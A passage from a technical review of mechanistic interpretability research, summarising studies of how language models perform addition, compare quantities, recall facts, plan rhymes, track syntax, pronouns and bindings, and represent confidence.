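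In those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many respond to a simple numerical pattern. One neuron is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, such a neuron might combine with others as follows (the other two rules and the equal weights are invented):

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 160 | Total |
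|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The rules identify 158 only when their effects are added together. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure compared the prompts that activate each neuron with the prompts that a rule should cover, and matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one rule.

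They tested this by setting the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy on prompts that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. The remaining accuracy is what one would expect if several rules support each answer. In a second test, ablating neurons from all the rules that apply to a prompt reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from rules that do not apply.

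The whole circuit, including its heads and MLP blocks, had an average faithfulness of 0.96. But this score compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so it can be high even when a wrong number has a slightly higher logit than the right answer. The explanation of the model's errors is also less well supported than the explanation of its correct answers. On average, prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons than prompts it got right, though the neurons in the wrong cases gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

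### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the representation of numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they ran GPT-J on each whole number from 0 to 360, the activations after the first layer contained strong repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They therefore modelled the vector for a number a as a weighted combination of nine quantities:

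a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each period T places the numbers on a circle, and the first term adds a straight line, so together they form a generalised helix. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°, and numbers with the same last digit share a position. Adding 7 and 5 means adding 252° and 180°. The result, 432°, is one full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small networks trained for modular addition.

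To test the helix, they ran the model on a prompt with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the vector fitted for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. The table gives the best layer in GPT-J for four tasks.

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
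| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal relevance, so having nine parameters does not by itself explain the fit's success. Removing the helix dimensions also hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector. The ordered years in GPT-2 lacked this kind of causal evidence. The lower scores for division and multiplication suggest that the helix leaves out something those tasks use.

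In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices that represent the two numbers to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted periodic functions to the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons. With the fitted values in place of the real ones, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

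"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" could not isolate how the models perform the addition itself, but suggests that the blocks may use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The helix for the sum also had a weaker causal effect in Llama than in the other two models.

### Separate paths for size and last digit

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path in the graph estimated the sum and another computed its last digit from 6 and 9. The estimate and the last digit are enough to get the answer without a carry, because if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, only 95 ends in 5.

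Arora and colleagues looked for similar parts among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they tested how well each neuron's attribution score separated sums with a given last digit from the rest. They rated the separation on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron reached 0.9 or higher, counting neurons whose attribution scores tended to be lower for sums with that digit.

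They also searched for remainders after division by every number from 2 to 9, a useful check because a search through so many neurons could find impressive patterns by chance. They found almost nothing apart from one neuron that tracks whether sums are odd or even and one that tracks multiples of 5. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may track the approximate sum instead. The automatic labels would have been little help in finding these neurons. For example, the label for a neuron that tracks sums ending in 7 refers to years and US presidents.

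Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 8B infers from examples in the prompt that it should add some fixed number. They traced this ability to three attention heads and a six-dimensional subspace that carries the number to be added. Four of the dimensions track the number's last digit and two track its overall size. The subspace does not explain how the model then does the addition.

### How far the accounts of addition conflict

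| Account | What it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rules | When neurons are active and which answers they raise | Why the rules take these forms |
| Helix | The vectors that carry the numbers and their sum | How two helices become one |
| Size and last digit | Paths between features on particular prompts | How heads choose where to attend |
| Six-dimensional subspace | A number inferred from examples | The addition that follows |

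The first two accounts both cover GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain why they disagree. But they describe the models at different levels. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum. The input is 1 when s ends in 5, about 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and lower otherwise. With a threshold of 0.9, the neuron is active only for sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would say that the neuron follows a rule about the last digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads the sum's position on a circle.

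Nikankin and colleagues argue that the whole process doesn't amount to an algorithm, and regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that it does, though they accept that the Clock could be one method among several. The answer depends on what the middle MLP blocks compute, a step that nobody has isolated. If they multiply sines and cosines in a uniform way, "algorithm" is a fair description. If thousands of neurons each cover a small region of the possible inputs, the sum could still end up on a helix without any such calculation.

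None of the accounts needs a variable for the carry, which may help explain why searches for one did so poorly. The accounts come mainly from models that store a two-digit number as one token. Gemma 2 stores each digit as a separate token, so it must have at least some extra step to combine them.

### Comparing quantities with units

In June 2026, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, extended the idea of narrow rules to questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The correct answer depends on the sign of a margin:

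margin = (log of first number − log of second number) + (log of first unit − log of second unit)

In base-10 logarithms, the number difference here is about +1.96 and the unit difference is −2. The margin is their sum, about −0.04, so 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy was high when the margin was far from zero and dropped sharply near zero, where most of the errors occurred.

To find out what determines the language models' choices, Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple linear models, called surrogates, to predict how strongly a language model favours the first quantity. The table shows how much of the variation in new examples each surrogate explained for Qwen3 4B Base and metric lengths.

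| What the surrogate uses | All examples | Margin within 0.2 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the number and unit differences | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Exact number and unit differences | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Exact margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |

Which number is larger and which unit is larger together predict the model's preference better than the exact values do. The low scores for the exact margin in the last column are partly unavoidable, since the margin hardly varies in that range. The 0.76 is more informative because it shows that the model's choices there follow a pattern rather than being noise around the right answer.

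Sasaki and colleagues then used DAS to look for subspaces that carry the number difference and the unit difference. Each exchange takes the two variables from separate source prompts. For example, if one source has a number difference of +2 and the other has a unit difference of −3, the sum is −1, so the model should now choose the second quantity. At every layer they reported, exchanging these variables gave the predicted answer more often than exchanges based on three alternatives, including one that first converts both quantities to a common scale.

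This is good evidence about which intermediate quantities the models compute, but it doesn't show that the models combine them crudely. The program used for DAS adds the two exact differences, which gives the correct margin, so a model that compared quantities perfectly in this way would pass the same test. The evidence for heuristics therefore comes from the errors and the surrogates.

### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

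The standard example of recall is asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or it could first identify Texas. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those that promote "Austin". Their graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

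The researchers tested the middle step by switching off the Texas features and switching on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than an ablation because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the state whose features the researchers had switched on.

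Arora and colleagues used the weaker test in their replication in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, but the researchers did not choose which state. They also found a neuron, associated with naming capitals, that had a consistent role across 50 such questions. Changing the activation of this neuron alone made the state, rather than its capital, the top answer in most cases, as if the model had stopped after the first step.

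The J-lens swaps described earlier also insert a chosen concept. Their results suggest the same kind of middle step in Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the swaps did not always produce the expected answer.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse, even though it writes one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

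Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point made the model write a line ending in "habit". Adding features for "green" made it write a different line ending in "green", even though this doesn't rhyme. Across a sample of poems, the new line ended with the inserted word about 70% of the time. The earlier words of the line also changed, which means that the features affect how the model gets to the final word as well as the word itself.

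Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some plans, or the model may not always make one. Nainani and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemma 2 2B writes the same kind of poem by improvising, so the result for Haiku doesn't hold for every model that can rhyme.

### Coverage and the models' own explanations

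These examples are not a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs are incomplete because of pruning, error nodes and frozen attention. The high coverage figures for Greater-Than and arithmetic apply to whole heads and MLP blocks on narrow sets of prompts, and coverage tends to fall as the explanation becomes more specific.

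Addition and the Dallas question both involve parallel routes, which add to the difficulty. As with the backup heads in the IOI circuit, removing one route may change the answer only slightly, and finding one route doesn't rule out others.

Asking a model how it reached an answer can't replace tracing its computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for the same sum instead showed the paths for rough size and last digit. The text that models learn from often explains the school method but doesn't describe the model's own internal method.

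## What the searches found about grammar, reference and confidence

Linguists often describe different sentences as instances of the same rule. A subspace search can test whether a model treats them alike by learning a direction on one kind of sentence and swapping activations along that direction in another kind. Researchers have used the same test to study how models keep track of people and objects, and how they represent whether an answer is right.

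### Filler-gap dependencies

In "What did she buy?", "what" is the object of "buy" but comes at the front of the sentence, leaving nothing after the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. The same dependency between filler and gap occurs in embedded questions ("I know what she bought") and in topicalised sentences ("The book, she bought"). The filler changes what can follow the verb. "I know what she bought" is complete, but "I know that she bought" still needs an object.

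Three studies from 2026 used DAS, the method that learns which directions act like a named variable, to find where models store the presence of a filler. Each learned a single direction and measured how far exchanging it shifts the odds between the two endings:

odds = P(source's ending) / P(base's ending)

score = ln(odds after the exchange) − ln(odds before)

For example, if a full stop is ten times less likely than "the" before the exchange and ten times more likely afterwards, the score is 2.3 + 2.3 = 4.6.

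#### Across languages

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction learned in one language works in others. They covered 15 languages, four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, and three constructions: filler-gap dependencies, subject–verb agreement, and matching a pronoun's gender to a name. Directions learned in one language controlled the same construction in other languages significantly better than they controlled the other two constructions. They also worked better on the same construction than on a control with unrelated, ungrammatical endings such as "dog" and "run".

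Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax, for all three constructions and at every position in the sentence. Belonging to the same language family had a less consistent effect, and it made no significant difference for filler-gap dependencies.

A full stop marks the gap in every language Boguraev and colleagues tested, so a direction that only made a full stop more likely could transfer without involving grammar. To check for this, they tested the directions on grammatical endings that had not appeared in training, and transfer generally stayed above the controls. The directions also worked at words well before the ending. But the filler-gap test covered only seven languages, all Indo-European.

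They also conclude that transfer depends little on how much text the model saw in each language. In mGPT, the one model whose training data is public, the correlation between the amount of text in a language and its overall transfer was about 0.2 for two constructions but 0.72 for gender agreement. With 7 to 13 languages per construction, these correlations aren't enough to confirm or reject the conclusion.

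#### Why some constructions block the dependency

"I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong to most English speakers. Linguists call the joined verb phrases an island, because a filler outside them ("what") can't link to a gap inside them (the missing object of "loves"). "I know what she looked down and saw" also joins two verb phrases with "and", but it sounds fine.

*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compared 25 models with human ratings of 33 such phrases. For each phrase, it measured how much replacing "that" with "what" raises a model's log odds of a gap. This increase correlated with the human ratings at between 0.54 and 0.80, depending on the model.

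Boguraev and Mahowald then learned a filler direction in GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B from simple sentences such as "I saw what she got", and swapped it in the joined phrases. The swap had more effect on the phrases where the model expected a gap. They conclude that these phrases use the ordinary filler-gap mechanism and that islands block it to varying degrees.

Part of this correlation follows from how the measures are defined. Exchanging the whole vector at the last position after the last layer would give a DAS score equal to the change in log odds from "that" to "what". Where that change is small, no single direction can transfer much. The better evidence for a shared mechanism is that a direction learned without any joined phrases works at all on the acceptable ones.

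Boguraev and Mahowald also looked for a direction that controls the blocking itself. They trained it on clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable phrases, and phrases of intermediate acceptability tended to fall between the two. To interpret the direction in GPT-2, they measured where 100,000 short passages from old books fell along it. In these passages, "and" tended to join successive actions near the acceptable end, as in "crept up and stolen", and things near the unacceptable end, as in "meat and bread".

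The results suggest that the model represents these two uses of "and" differently, but they don't rule out a simpler cue, such as whether the first verb takes an object. A classifier that used only word vectors for the first verb phrase correctly sorted all 16 phrases in this experiment.

#### With a child's amount of data

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, studied a model with GPT-2 small's architecture that was trained on about 100 million words. This is far less than most models read, and roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12. They learned filler directions at 19 stages of training. The best score on questions was near zero after 1 million tokens. The effects were still weak, at about 3, after 10 million tokens, and strong effects (above 8) appeared only after about 50 million.

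By the end, the direction transferred between questions and topicalised sentences, but with a smaller effect:

| Direction learned on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalised sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalised sentences | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Desai and Nair had expected questions to transfer better because they are much more common. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) had found that pattern across seven constructions in Pythia 6.9B. In Desai and Nair's experiments, the rarer construction transferred better, though the difference disappeared with further training. Transfer was also stronger when both sentences had a living filler, such as "who", or both had a non-living one, such as "what", so the direction encodes more than an abstract rule.

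Children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at about 18 months. Desai and Nair infer that human learners need built-in biases specific to language. Their results show that this model needs more data than a child does. But the model learned only from text, while children also see what people are talking about and interact with them, so the gap could have several causes. Desai and Nair also acknowledge that punctuation may have affected the scores.

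### Keeping to a person's stated pronoun

If a text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", the right pronoun for the technician is still "they". A model that repeats the latest pronoun would output "she", and one that relies on a stereotype about technicians might output "he". In earlier tests, adding one sentence about another person lowered models' accuracy by 34%, although people made almost no errors.

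In June 2026, Trinley and colleagues searched six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters for subspaces that match these three explanations. At the best layer, each explanation reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at least 0.60 in every model.

Testing each subspace on prompts designed for the others gave clearer results. In Gemma 2 9B, the subspace for the latest pronoun was clearly distinct, scoring 0.99 on its own prompts and 0.12 or less on the rest. The correct procedure retrieves the technician together with the stated pronoun. On prompts for this procedure, its subspace did not score highest in any of the six models, so there is only weak evidence that the procedure has a separate subspace.

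Trinley and colleagues also say that a mixture of the three explanations accounts for 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour. These figures measure how closely predicted pronoun probabilities matched the actual ones, not the share of answers explained. The measure is lenient, since the correct procedure alone scored at least 0.86 in nine of the ten models they tested this way. Leaving that procedure out of the mixture usually made little difference, and in OLMo 2 13B it raised the score from 0.953 to 0.975. The probabilities came from exchanging whole activations, not the learned subspaces.

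Their experiments on attention heads give more direct evidence of competing processes. In OLMo 2 1B, ablating 11 heads that copy the pronoun tied to the occupation cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, while ablating 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. In Qwen 2.5 7B, ablating one head that copies the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Each test used only 50 examples, and ablating the heads that copy the occupation's pronoun had almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

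### Which object belongs to whom

If Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, a model has to track which drink goes with which person and container. Several studies suggest that models use the order of mention, in addition to any direct link they may store between "Carla" and "coffee".

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a low-dimensional subspace that mainly encodes this order. When they changed an activation along the order direction, the model tended to connect the entity to a different attribute. In the example, moving Carla from second place to first should make the model answer "beer". This resembles the IOI circuit, where the position of the repeated name has more effect than the name itself.

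Prakash and colleagues set out a fuller account in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), using Llama 3 70B. Their hypothesised program has three main steps:

1. **Mark the order.** Each character, object and drink gets a marker for its place in the order of mention. Carla, the cup and coffee are each second of their kind.
2. **Find the drink's marker.** The program stores copies of the character's and object's markers with the drink's marker. A question about Carla and the cup recreates the same pair, which works like an address and retrieves "second drink".
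3. **Find the word.** The program uses the marker "second drink" to look back at the text and retrieve "coffee".

With such a program, the model can use the same steps for any names and drinks. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues had already traced a circuit of attention heads that track entities by position, and found that fine-tuning strengthens this mechanism instead of replacing it. However, Trinley and colleagues cite work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026), who found that a purely positional account generalises poorly as the number of entities grows and proposed combining the positional mechanism with others.

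### Reported and imagined situations

A cup can be blue in reality, green in a painting and red in someone's belief. In July 2026, Steele and colleagues claimed that models use one mechanism, which they call a router, to select which of these values to read. They distinguish the router from the stored value, here the colour.

To test the router, they used the transfer test described earlier, with subspaces of eight directions. To compare models, they rescaled the share of successful exchanges:

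transfer index = (other contexts − random subspaces) / (same context − random subspaces)

An index of 0 means the subspace does no better than random subspaces in other contexts, and 1 means it works as well in other contexts as in its own.

| Model | Success in the same context | Success in other contexts | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.00 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
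| Falcon3 3B | 1.00 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.71 |

Steele and colleagues had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. All three averages met this threshold, but individual runs on Qwen and Falcon3 fell as low as 0.67 and 0.66. Subspaces learned on paintings transferred less well than the others. The future was not among the original contexts, but a subspace learned on the past also worked for it in 81% to 90% of exchanges, compared with about 30% for random subspaces.

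The router does not transfer to every new context. For "Alice used to believe", the model reused the directions that store the colour in her present belief, but the routers for past and present belief had no effect on each other. Steele and colleagues interpret this as the model building a new router for a combined context. They also leave open whether two imagined contexts have separable routers. Some of the transfer between simple contexts could therefore come from a general signal for "not the real value" rather than a full system for labelling situations.

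Different uses of a value can depend on different directions, even within one context. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen a rule that assigned objects to Anna or Ben by colour. Swapping one subspace always changed the colour the model reported and never changed the person it chose. Swapping another always changed the person but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where swapping the first subspace also changed the person 49% of the time.

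### Right and wrong answers

"The Confidence Manifold", published in February 2026, examines how many directions separate a model's activations on correct answers from those on incorrect ones. Cho and colleagues found that two to eight directions gave the best separation in all 11 models they tested. In GPT-2, the score was 0.76 with three directions and 0.62 with 32, while guessing would score 0.5.

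The directions came from a method that uses the labels, and extra directions can lower its score by fitting noise in a limited set of examples. So the count shows how many directions help a classifier, which may not be how many the model uses. Cho and colleagues therefore compared three interventions:

| Intervention | Main result | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering along one direction | Error rate in Qwen2 7B moved between 61% and 52% | The direction affects answers |
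| Erasing the direction | Separation fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in five models | A linear probe needs it |
| Exchanging a subspace with DAS | Separation was best with one to five directions in five models | A small subspace is enough |

The results are compatible, but they concern different questions. Across six models, steering along the direction changed the error rate by 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points, so the direction influences answers but does not control most of them. In Qwen2 7B, steering along a random direction changed the error rate by only 0.8 points.

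Erasure was tested on a probe, so it doesn't show that the model needs the direction to answer correctly. It also can't determine the number of dimensions, because removing one direction is enough to stop a linear probe from making a two-way distinction. Cho and colleagues base their limit of five causal dimensions on DAS alone. Even with DAS, the best size isn't a strict upper limit, since Mistral 7B's score fell only from 0.927 to 0.906 when they used 32 directions instead of three.

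The advantage of looking inside the model also depends on the questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 in four models, while methods based on the output scored 0.44 to 0.64. On three more ordinary datasets, asking Qwen2 7B how likely an answer was to be true worked about as well as using its activations. The researchers supplied the answers in all of these tests, so we don't know whether the same directions would detect errors in text the model writes freely.

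### Names the model doesn't know

Lindsey and colleagues propose a different mechanism for uncertainty in Claude 3.5 Haiku, based on whether the model recognises a name. In their attribution graphs, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, so the model replies that it doesn't know when the name is invented. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress these default ones, and the model answers.

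When researchers switched on the features for a known answer during a question about an invented person, Haiku made up a sport for him. This suggests that false answers can arise when a name is familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even if the model hasn't learned the particular fact. For example, Haiku recognised the name of a well-known AI researcher and credited him with a paper he had not written.

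Recognising a name is different from representing whether an answer is correct. A question about a common misconception may contain only familiar names, so this mechanism would not make the model decline to answer. Researchers have also linked refusal of harmful requests to a low-dimensional subspace.

### How much the models reuse

The filler and router results are good evidence that models reuse some directions across sentences that look different. In both cases, the later computation has to determine the same kind of thing, either whether to expect an object or which value to read. Correctness directions, by contrast, did not always transfer between datasets. Each dataset had a small subspace that separated right from wrong answers, but the direction learned on TruthfulQA was almost at right angles to the one learned on HaluEval, another question-answering dataset, and scored below chance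 on HaluEval.

In the five instruction-tuned models, training on several datasets together raised the score on a dataset left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91. The datasets may share some signal, but training on one wasn't enough to find it. A model may process two tasks differently even when people give both the same label, such as "correctness".

Two contexts can also share a subspace without sharing a circuit. Steele and colleagues found that the heads that write the colour to the output overlap only partly between contexts, and that the most important heads for paintings and for reality did not overlap at all. The reverse may be true of pronouns. Trinley and colleagues suggest that the correct procedure and the stereotype use the same copying heads but start from different information. To show that two tasks share a mechanism, researchers would need to compare both the directions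 and the components that write and read them.
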